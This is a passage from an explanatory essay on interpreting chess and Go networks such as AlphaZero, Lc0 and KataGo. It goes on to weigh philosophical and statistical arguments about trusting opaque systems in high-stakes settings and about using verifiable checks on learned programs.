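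The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts the network's value output from six of Stockfish's evaluation terms. Material began to matter after about 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, reached a similar view from games between versions of AlphaZero at different stages of training, before he saw the other results. He thought the network at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely. The network at 32,000 steps evaluated it well and won all 100 games between the two. Kramnik attributed the next improvement mainly to better evaluation of king safety.

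A concept that a probe can detect may still play no part in the choice of move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation. For example, probes could detect Stockfish's "imbalance" term in the early layers but not in the last layer before the outputs, and the term had almost no weight in the formula for the value.

For some concepts, accuracy falls again in the later layers, closest to the choice of move. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its later layers became less useful for predicting Stockfish's material score. Lomasov and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in another chess network, where accuracy on human concepts fell from as much as 85% in early layers to between 50% and 65% in deep ones. Guessing would score 50% on a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of each answer. The deep layers may still contain the concepts in a form that a simple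 formula cannot extract. They may also be calculating something people have no name for.

Even a complete list of the concepts a network has learned might not explain its choice of move. DeepMind's researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and compared the networks in the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the other reply between 86% and 89%. Chess knowledge shared by all four networks could not explain this difference.

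### Look-ahead without search

The probes gave an early hint that AlphaZero's network looks ahead somewhat even without the search. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. In 12 of them, the probe's score was much better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such captures because its search plays them out. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest of it.

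Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested whether a transformer from Lc0 looks ahead in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They used only its policy, which is rated above 2,600 on Lichess even without search. The network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could check whether the activations on the squares of future moves affect its choice of move.

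In one of their puzzles, White's only winning move is a knight sacrifice on g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, the activations for h4 should be important, even though no piece moves there until the third ply.

The researchers measured this with activation patching, which takes three runs of the network:

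1. They run the network on the puzzle and record the probability of the correct move.
2. They run it on an altered board, with one small change that spoils the solution, and record the activations.
3. They run it on the puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

If the probability of the correct move falls in the third run, the replaced numbers carried information that the network needed. The researchers chose alterations that strongly affected this network but had little effect on a weaker one, because an alteration that could be detected with a simple rule of thumb would not reveal look-ahead.

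Researchers ran the test on 22,500 puzzles. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations for the square where the third ply lands had an average effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. As expected, the altered square also mattered in early layers, and the first move's landing square mattered in late layers. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle would, on average, have cut 50% only to about 37%.

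The researchers also found part of the information's route. In a transformer, components called attention heads pass information between squares, and each head has a weight for each of the 4,096 ordered pairs of squares. One head often passes information from the landing square of the third ply back to that of the first. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting this single weight to zero had an effect large enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Using a probe, the researchers could also identify the third ply from the activations in 92% of the puzzles.

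The patching results are stronger evidence than probes alone, because changing the activations changed the move's probability. However, the researchers selected puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept those that this network solved and a weaker one could not. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

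A follow-up by Cruz (2025), *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined how far the look-ahead reaches. The landing squares of the fifth and seventh plies also affected the first move in some types of puzzle. A probe could read the seventh ply slightly better from the trained network than from one with random parameters, but its accuracy was low, and Cruz thinks the seventh ply is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, disturbing the third ply of one line often made the network favour the other, so it seems to compare alternatives.

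Cruz could not determine whether the network's look-ahead is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. It differs from alpha-beta search, which covers every reply except those it can prove irrelevant. When the opponent's reply lands on a square where no other move in the line lands, patching that square has little effect, although probes can read the reply from the activations. No theorem establishes which replies the network considers, so finding look-ahead in some puzzles does not guarantee that the network will find a refutation in the next one.

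### Correct moves that the last layers override

Normally, only the last layer's activations reach the part of the network that produces the policy. The logit lens sends an earlier layer's activations there directly, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped calculating at that layer. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted this method to the network that Jenner's team had studied.

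In one mate-in-two puzzle, the top move in the early layers is a capture. By the middle of the network it is a check, and a few layers later it is a quiet rook move. The correct move, a knight sacrifice, ranks first only in the full network's output. In a tournament between policies taken from different layers, the policy was rated 1,082 after 11 layers, 1,670 after 14 and 2,268 after all 15, so the last layer added almost 600 points.

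In other puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some layer and then drops to a lower rank. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. Selecting puzzles in almost the same way as Jenner's team, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In each, the network also gave the winning side's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

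In 63% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first when only the second half of the last layer remained, so it is unlikely that one of the many layers just hit on it by chance. The tests from the look-ahead study also gave similar results on these puzzles. The landing square of the third ply was again unusually important, and a probe could read that ply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the solved puzzles. The network seems to compute the winning line and then output a different move.

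The moves the network abandons are usually sacrifices. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line leaves the player temporarily behind in material. The selection method favours such puzzles, but in a more general set of 10,000, the share was also higher for forgotten puzzles (57%) than for solved ones (26%). In 68% of the 8,648 puzzles, the network preferred a quiet move, with no capture or check.

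In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the policy ranked highest. Grupen and colleagues also found, in small games, that the two outputs of one network can contradict each other.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. For each layer, they calculated how its preferred moves would change Stockfish's scores for king safety and threats, and found that late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety and less to attack. They tested this by steering, which means adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations to shift the network's preferences in a chosen direction. When they steered the next-to-last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

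This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, because steering in random directions helped far less, but it is weaker evidence that caution is the whole cause. Nearly nine in ten of these puzzles reward a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive would solve many of them whatever the original fault was. In the general set, the same steering also solved 34% of the puzzles that the network had not solved at any layer, so it could not have been restoring a correct answer in those cases. Across the general set, it gained 519 puzzles and lost 129 that the network had solved before.

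The training method does not seem to favor the wrong moves. When the researchers ran the search that supplies the policy's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93% of its visits went to the correct move. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network favored cautious moves, which work in ordinary games but fail in these puzzles. The complete program also finds the right move with enough search, but it takes longer because the last layer gives that move a low prior.

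For verification, this means that a proof about one part of a network need not establish anything about its output. Even if someone proved that the look-ahead in this network always identifies a mate in two, the policy could still prefer another move, because the last layer might override the result. In a basic alpha-beta program, a line of code picks the move with the highest score from the search, and a programmer can check that line. For the network, the proof would have to cover all the later layers as well. A tester can make the opposite mistake by concluding from a wrong move that the network failed to find the right one.

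The researchers saw forgotten puzzles in several Lc0 networks but tested the causes in only one. They have not found the mechanism that makes that network favor cautious moves.

### Splitting a network into features

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead split a whole network into parts and tried to name them. They used BT4, a larger Lc0 transformer than the one in the look-ahead studies.

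Individual units are difficult to interpret because one unit often takes part in several calculations, like the two units that measured danger and mobility together. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for each part of each layer, which has to produce nearly the same output using 16,384 features. Only 30 of these can be active on a square at once, which encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing. Three chess players rated how consistent the features were from 1 to 5. Features from the attention parts averaged 3.73 and those from the other parts 4.15, while the network's original units averaged 2.05.

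The researchers gave some of the features a description and wrote a rule to test it. Precision is the share of a feature's activations in which the description holds. Recall is the share of all cases fitting the description in which the feature is active. These are some of the results:

| Description of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that the player's pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
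| Squares the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Squares the opponent's rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A check that costs the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of immediate mate by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The descriptions fit pieces and their movements well, but tactics much less well. The feature named after mating threats is inactive in nine out of ten cases of such a threat, and a third of its activations occur where there is none. Lin and colleagues think features miss cases mainly because their descriptions are too broad, and several narrower features divide the cases between them.

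To explain a particular move, the researchers switch off one feature at a time, keep those that affect the move's probability, and trace how they affect each other. Their main example is a position where White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The policy gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1% for another queen capture.

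Several features in this position do what a chess player would expect. White's bishop on d3 supports the queen on h7, and three features carry information from d3 to h7. Blocking this connection lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares that Black's rook defends, and it is correctly inactive on h7. Activating it there, as if the rook defended the pawn, cut the probability to 9.3%.

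Surprisingly, White's own pawn on g2 affects how the network rates the mate, although the pawn has no bearing on it. When the researchers removed the pawn, the network gave the mate 91.7%. When they left it on the board but switched off the feature that detects it, the figure was 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overrates the pawn's defensive role and so underrates the mate.

They have clearly found the input that causes the error, but their account of the steps in between is less convincing. They trace its effect through a feature for exchanging queens and another for threats from Black's rook. Changing the first raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, and changing the second lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2. Switching off the pawn feature raised the probability of the mate by almost 62 points, so most of that feature's effect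 must take other routes.

BT4 finds 99.6% of mates in one without search, so this position is a rare failure. Even a very short search would correct it, because the mating move has a high prior and the rules code detects checkmate.

The method also shows that it is difficult to explain why the network ranks one move above another, because a person would have to understand two largely separate sets of features. The researchers listed the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two highest-ranked moves in a position. On average, only 7% of the features on the two lists combined appeared on both.

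### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The methods described so far explain a network using concepts that people already have. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and tried to teach them to people.

The researchers began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. In each position, the search provides a line that AlphaZero chooses and others that it rejects. They recorded the network's activations along these lines and looked for a weighted sum that is higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones at every step. The method favours sums that use few activations. Each such sum is a candidate concept, but its meaning is still unknown at this stage.

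Many candidates are useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing the concept, and trained it on some of them. A useful concept should help it in other positions of the same kind, and more than training on random positions does. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.
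- **Novelty.** They compared the activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games with those from the same number in grandmaster games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters. But the second filter measures what appears in human games, and players may know ideas they seldom use.

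Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. They first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves and main lines for the same puzzles, with no description of the concept. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
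|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the results vary too much between concepts for that to be right. The smallest standard error that fits the counts is about 0.3, and even then the gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

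The cause of the gain is less clear. The researchers do not describe a control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions between the two tests. The players may have improved just because they learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility, though they think it is less likely with such experienced players. They present the study as a proof of concept.

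A puzzle from the first round illustrates one of the successful concepts. The grandmaster chose the natural move for White, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then withdraws the bishop to e3. In one later line, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better there because the pawn's move to h6 has exposed Black's king, and would be losing without it. The same grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

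The researchers admit that it is hard to see exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster may have learned to find such moves without being able to state the idea behind them. The study therefore provides some evidence that people can learn from a network, but it does little to help a user who wants a reason for a particular move.

The teaching experiment also does not show that AlphaZero itself uses these concepts to choose its moves. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), includes a test of whether AlphaZero uses known strategic themes, but not the new concepts. Strengthening a theme's pattern in the activations could improve AlphaZero's results on puzzles about that theme, so those patterns influence the policy.

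### What Go players have learned from programs

Professional Go players have studied with strong programs for years, and their games may show what they have learned from them. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) compared professional games from 1980 to 2026 with games between programs.

Researchers used KataGo, which predicts who will end up controlling each point, to measure what they call strategic tension. Tension is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on each other. The researchers added a stone at a random empty point, checked which groups and contested areas changed their predicted owner together, and repeated this many times. They then combined these links into a single number for the whole position.

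Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, began rising around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before. Games since 2016 are close to those of Leela Zero, a superhuman program. Greater skill alone would not explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger.

Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals have learned from programs to keep more of the board unsettled. This tendency peaked just after AlphaGo's victory, which fits their conclusion, but it began rising eight years earlier. The researchers link the start of the rise to the first MCTS programs, but no program of that time could beat a professional on even terms, so professionals are unlikely to have learned it from them. The study also has no data on which players trained with a program, and playing styles may have changed for other reasons.

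Even if the account is right, the players learned from a program's moves and estimates, and nobody had to look inside its network. Professionals may have come to play more like the programs without knowing why the programs play that way.

### How much of the play is explained?

No study gives a percentage for how much of a network's play people can now explain, but some figures indicate the scale. BT4's replacement layers have about 490,000 features, and Lin and colleagues list rule tests for 21 of them, some as simple as detecting a pawn. Each replacement reproduces more than 60% of the variation in the output of the part it replaces, but not all of it, so understanding every feature would still leave some of the calculation unexplained. McGrath and colleagues also tried splitting AlphaZero's activations into components without choosing concepts in advance, and most of the components in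 the later layers remain unexplained.

The evidence for look-ahead comes from 2.5% of the puzzles that Jenner's team started with. Many of the others were too easy to be informative, and the network may solve them by simpler means, which the study did not examine. The findings come from at least three different networks, so they cannot simply be combined. None of these studies investigates the cause of the circular-group error in Go, so the explanation for it still rests on Wu's edited positions.

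Most of this work explains a single evaluation of one position. AlphaZero's search can make millions of evaluations before it selects a move, and that move may differ from the one the policy rated highest.

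## Is a superhuman record enough for trust where errors are costly?

AlphaZero clearly wins, although nobody can yet explain most of what its network calculates. Its record may be enough reason to trust it in chess, where a mistake only loses a game. Doctors, judges and engineers also use programs whose workings they cannot follow, and a mistake there can harm someone's health or take away their freedom. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether good results alone justify relying on such a program.

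### The case for judging by results

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, accept that most scientific computing is opaque to every human, but argue that scientists can still be justified in believing its results.

According to Alvin Goldman, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. His example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, and the drinker needn't know how the machine works.

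Durán and Formanek ask for more than a record of success. They name four sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement between models with different structures, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Anyone who appeals to one of these sources must also have reasons to think it is reliable. In Go, for example, agreement between programs would have been misleading, because several programs of similar design share KataGo's weakness in handling rings of stones.

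In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and gives an example of a good record that justifies nothing. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to separate criminals from other people, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán still denies that anyone may conclude from a person's face that they are a criminal. In his view, reliability is "not merely a matter of track record" but also depends on sound methods, knowledge of the subject and the scrutiny of other researchers.

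This verdict is sensible, but it weakens the theory as a defence of superhuman players. People can reject the face classifier because they know enough about crime and faces to see that the inference is absurd, but they don't know enough to judge a move that no grandmaster understands. Durán also defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time, which is too low a standard where one error can kill.

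Medicine also supports judging a system by its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments based on plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they thought this would prevent a recurrence, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. If an unexplained system detects a disease more often than an explainable one, choosing the explainable one means missing more cases.

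Some authors have therefore called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice". *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, replies that a system's accuracy helps patients only if doctors use it, and use it well, so doctors may reasonably prefer a less accurate system that they can interpret. The comparison with drugs also has limits, because regulators approve a drug for particular uses, after trials on patients like those who will take it, and nobody searches for patients it would harm.

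Other replies accept reliability as the aim but question how to judge it. When a doctor and a program disagree, reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that in many high-stakes settings nobody knows which one that is. In chess, ratings show which player is more reliable. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating how well people and a system perform together as one of several signs of reliability. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the assessment must include the system's users and the ethical stakes. They add that anyone who acts on a result needs a justification they can access, which usually requires institutions to divide up the work of checking.

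### The case against black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that we need not choose between accuracy and understanding. Contrary to a common assumption, Rudin says, a model often doesn't have to be complicated to be accurate when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age or number of convictions.

The main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

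A judge can check those rules in seconds. COMPAS uses 130 factors, so mistakes in filling in its form are likely. If 1% of the entries are wrong, about 73% of forms contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Rudin doesn't think that explaining a black box with a simpler model is enough to justify trusting it where errors are costly. If the simpler model reproduces 90% of the black box's decisions, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user can't tell which ones those are. A simpler model that reproduced every decision would make the black box unnecessary.

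Readable models are not always as good as black boxes. In chess, Stockfish became stronger as soon as it introduced a network. This doesn't contradict Rudin, who allows that some high-stakes task might require a black box and says only that she has never come across one. She suggests banning black boxes for certain decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This ban would not cover a network like AlphaZero's, because nobody has written a readable evaluation of the same strength. People can find out whether a medical or legal task is more like chess or more like the Broward County data only by trying to build both kinds of model. Rudin's weaker proposal would at least make developers of black boxes try, because they would have to report how accurate interpretable models are.

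### Three kinds of transparency

Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that people can have one of three kinds of transparency about a program without having the others. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data.

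Deep Blue's designers knew its algorithm and its code, but they couldn't always reproduce a run. A programmer can record every number in an AlphaZero run and knows the procedure that trained the network. But the trained network lacks functional transparency, since nobody can state the rules by which it judges a position.

Creel agrees that a record of success matters, but doesn't think it should end the search for understanding. Scientists often have no independent way to check a computed result, and transparency helps them find faults. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data of telescopes carried by balloons, and nobody could discover this by reading the code. But in another of Creel's examples, cosmologists found errors in widely used software by comparing the results of two packages. They could see that the results disagreed without insight into either program, just as testers found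 Lc0's blunders by comparing its own scores.

### Are people held to a lower standard?

People can't fully explain their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, point out that judges and loan officers rely on hunches, are often wrong about their own motives, and invent reasons afterwards. Nobody asks a judge for a record of brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people and machines should meet the same standard, and that it should rise with the stakes. For parole or medical screening, they want regular performance checks and the kind of explanations people give each other, such as which factors counted most.

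In three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022), people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, which is some evidence of a double standard. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think people do this because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill replies, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, that opaque AI systems carry different risks from opaque human minds. Human minds are similar to each other and change slowly, so people have long experience of how others go wrong. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they change quickly. The Go results support Hill. Other players can imagine making most of a professional's mistakes, whereas KataGo loses dozens of stones in positions that an amateur would handle correctly. Günther and Kasirzadeh,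 in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

Zerilli and colleagues make an exception for AI that becomes far more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They write that "a double standard would probably be justified" in that case, because regulators should then bring out the best that AI can achieve. Their argument therefore doesn't justify judging a superhuman system as leniently as a person.

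### What a record without failures can prove

Suppose a program fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that a program with a failure rate of p would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

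Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

n ≈ 3/p

To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. A program that fails once in 5,000 trials on average would still have a 55% chance of passing all 3,000, so such a record doesn't show that the program never fails.

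If one failure occurs, the testers need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim. If they then correct the program, they have to start again, because the earlier trials tested a different program. This is a particular problem for learned players, since even a little retraining can change all of a network's parameters.

For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual requirement is a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight. By the same formula, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined several ways of shortening the wait in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and found that none of them was enough:

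- **Testing many copies at once.** If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years on average to produce a single failure.
- **Extrapolating from repairs.** In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the same target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years.
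- **Running different programs side by side.** If two programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But testers can't confirm at such low rates that failures are independent. The Go programs that share a blind spot for rings show how badly this assumption can go wrong.

Fast testing helps when a system makes few decisions. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 16 months of testing before the first expected failure at that level of reliability. Games can be faster still. At the rate AlphaZero generated its training games, three billion games would take about 26 days.

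However, Butler and Finelli note that testers also have to know whether each answer is correct. Testers don't know this for most chess positions, so they can use millions of games to measure how rarely a program loses to certain opponents, but not how rarely it makes mistakes. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

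### When future cases differ from past ones

The formula assumes that the chance of failure stays the same, which is reasonable if future cases come from the same source as the tests. Suppose a program passes 3,000 trials, but 1% of the cases it later meets are of a kind absent from the tests, and it fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.5%, five times the limit the tests seemed to establish.

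Rudin describes a medical network that analysed X-ray images. Its developers found that it was using the word "portable", which appeared on some images and identified the type of X-ray machine. Portable machines are typically used for patients too ill to be moved, so the word can help predict disease within one hospital. In a hospital that labels its images differently, relying on the word could cause errors, however long the network's record in the first hospital.

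An adversary can change the mix of cases a system faces far more than moving to a new hospital would. The rings of stones that KataGo misjudges are rare in ordinary games, but an opponent who knows about this weakness can try to build one in every game.

Reliabilists can accept all this. Durán quotes the philosopher William Alston's definition of a reliable instrument as one that usually gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases". A record lists the cases the program has handled, but if nobody knows what the program responds to, it is hard to tell which new cases are similar enough to fall within that range.

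### How games differ from other settings

Chess has complete and exact rules that ordinary code can enforce, but no rulebook lists everything that can happen in a hospital or on a road, so less can be proved about a program that works there. Some real tasks, though, are much smaller than chess and easier to specify, such as the collision-avoidance advice that Katz and colleagues verified.

A Go program trains and competes under the same rules, but a driving simulator only approximates a real road. A clean record in the simulator therefore puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for simulated driving. Results from games make learned systems look safer than they would be where the simulation is imperfect.

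Everyone also agrees on who has won a game, whereas criminal justice data record arrests rather than crimes, so a system could predict arrests perfectly and still reproduce the biases of the police. Single decisions, however, are sometimes easier to check outside games. A biopsy can show whether a program was right about a tumour, while nobody can check most moves in the middle of a chess game.

Losing a game does little harm, so KataGo's developers can let it lose thousands of games and train it on the positions it got wrong. A hospital can't collect failures in this way. But because losses do so little harm, nobody had to certify KataGo before releasing it. Its weaknesses may therefore exaggerate the risk from a network that engineers had designed and tested for a dangerous task.

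Finally, ordinary testing is more informative where nobody gains from causing a failure, as in diagnosing disease, than it was for KataGo. A Go opponent may study a program to find its weak points. Someone trying to get past a fraud detector has the same motive, and may also be able to practise against the detector.

### What an explanation would add

An explanation can predict failures in cases that nobody has tested. Anyone who knew that the X-ray network used the word "portable" could foresee trouble with other equipment. But such predictions depend on the explanation being right. David Wu's account of KataGo's errors suggested that a transformer might avoid them, but the one that Tseng and colleagues trained did not. Wu also proposed his explanation only after an adversary had found the flaw.

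Responsibility depends less on explanation. Rudin worries that companies profit from black boxes without answering for individual mistakes, so that a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error while the company loses nothing. A law could make the company liable even if no one understands the network, much as a drug manufacturer can be liable for a medicine whose mechanism is unknown. Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty*, against the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, that scientists can take appropriate responsibility for the results of an opaque system. Explanation matters more when several people might be at fault. Deep Blue's team could trace its random move to the code that handled the time limit, whereas a network's wrong diagnosis might come from the training data, the design or the way the hospital used it.

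The strongest reason to want an explanation is that a person affected by a decision, such as a prisoner refused parole, may want to appeal. Zerilli and colleagues point out that nobody can appeal against a decision without knowing its basis. If a prisoner's form contains an error, hearing that the system is right 99.9% of the time helps little, because the prisoner needs to show that this decision is wrong. This reason doesn't apply in chess, because the loser of a game isn't entitled to know why the winner chose a move.

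A person can appeal a decision without a full account of how the network made it. Zerilli and colleagues give the example of a driver who learns that driving less at night would have qualified them for the cheapest car insurance rate. The driver can then check the figure for night driving and dispute it. Rudin doubts that such statements are enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and because relevant facts may be missing from the data.

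### Do explanations make people rely on a system more wisely?

Explanations can get people to use a helpful system they would otherwise ignore. Creel cites a lack of explanations as one reason doctors don't use diagnostic tools that have been shown to reduce errors. But people should follow a system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and greater use doesn't show that they can tell the difference.

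In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people classified reviews as positive or negative, or answered questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system. The system was about as accurate as they were. Its advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

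Simple models do not necessarily solve this problem. In a study published the same year, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. This is a reason not to expect a busy user to catch the errors, but it doesn't refute Rudin's case for interpretable models, which also rests on what experts can find when they examine a model at length.

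Explanations work better when they make an answer easier to check. In maze experiments published in 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when the task was hard and the explanation made the advice much easier to check. In chess, a short line ending in checkmate is such an explanation, because a player can go through the moves and look for an escape. A saliency map, which highlights pieces, is much harder to check, and some of the maps that Puri and colleagues tested made players worse at solving puzzles.

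## How can an unexplained player be used without trusting it?

A chess player can check a short line ending in checkmate without knowing how the program found it. Engineers use the same idea when they let a learned program propose an answer or action and have a simpler program, which people can verify, decide whether to accept it. This works best where a correct answer is easy to recognise or people can describe the danger exactly.

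### Networks that guide a proof

Killall-Go is a variant of Go in which Black tries to capture every white stone, and White wins by making one group that is safe from capture. On a seven-by-seven board, Black places two stones on the first move. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025) reports that many Go experts believe White still wins, and researchers are trying to prove it. A proof needs only one winning move at each of White's turns, but it must cover every reply by Black. A network can save a great deal of work by suggesting which white move to try first.

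AlphaZero's value output is a poor guide for a proof search. Suppose White has two winning moves, and proving the win takes 1,000 positions after one and a million after the other. AlphaZero may rate both close to 1, because its value output is trained to predict who wins, regardless of the size of the proof. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) describes an alternative, the proof cost network, which trains by self-play like AlphaZero but predicts the logarithm of the number of positions needed for a proof. The two moves would score 3 and 6 before rescaling, and the search would try the one with the smaller proof first.

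Older solvers estimated the remaining work without a network. Proof-number search counts the unsettled positions a program would still have to prove, and works on the move with the lowest count. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (2020) lists several games solved by searches of this type, including Go-Moku (five in a row) and Hex on a nine-by-nine board. The count covers only positions the search has already reached, whereas a network can estimate the work beyond them.

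The solver in *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (2024) combines a proof cost network with two exact methods. Benson's algorithm identifies white groups that Black could never capture even if White passed on every turn. Relevance zones reduce the number of black replies the solver has to search. If White's winning line depends only on the stones in one corner, it also works against any black move elsewhere, so one line can refute dozens of replies.

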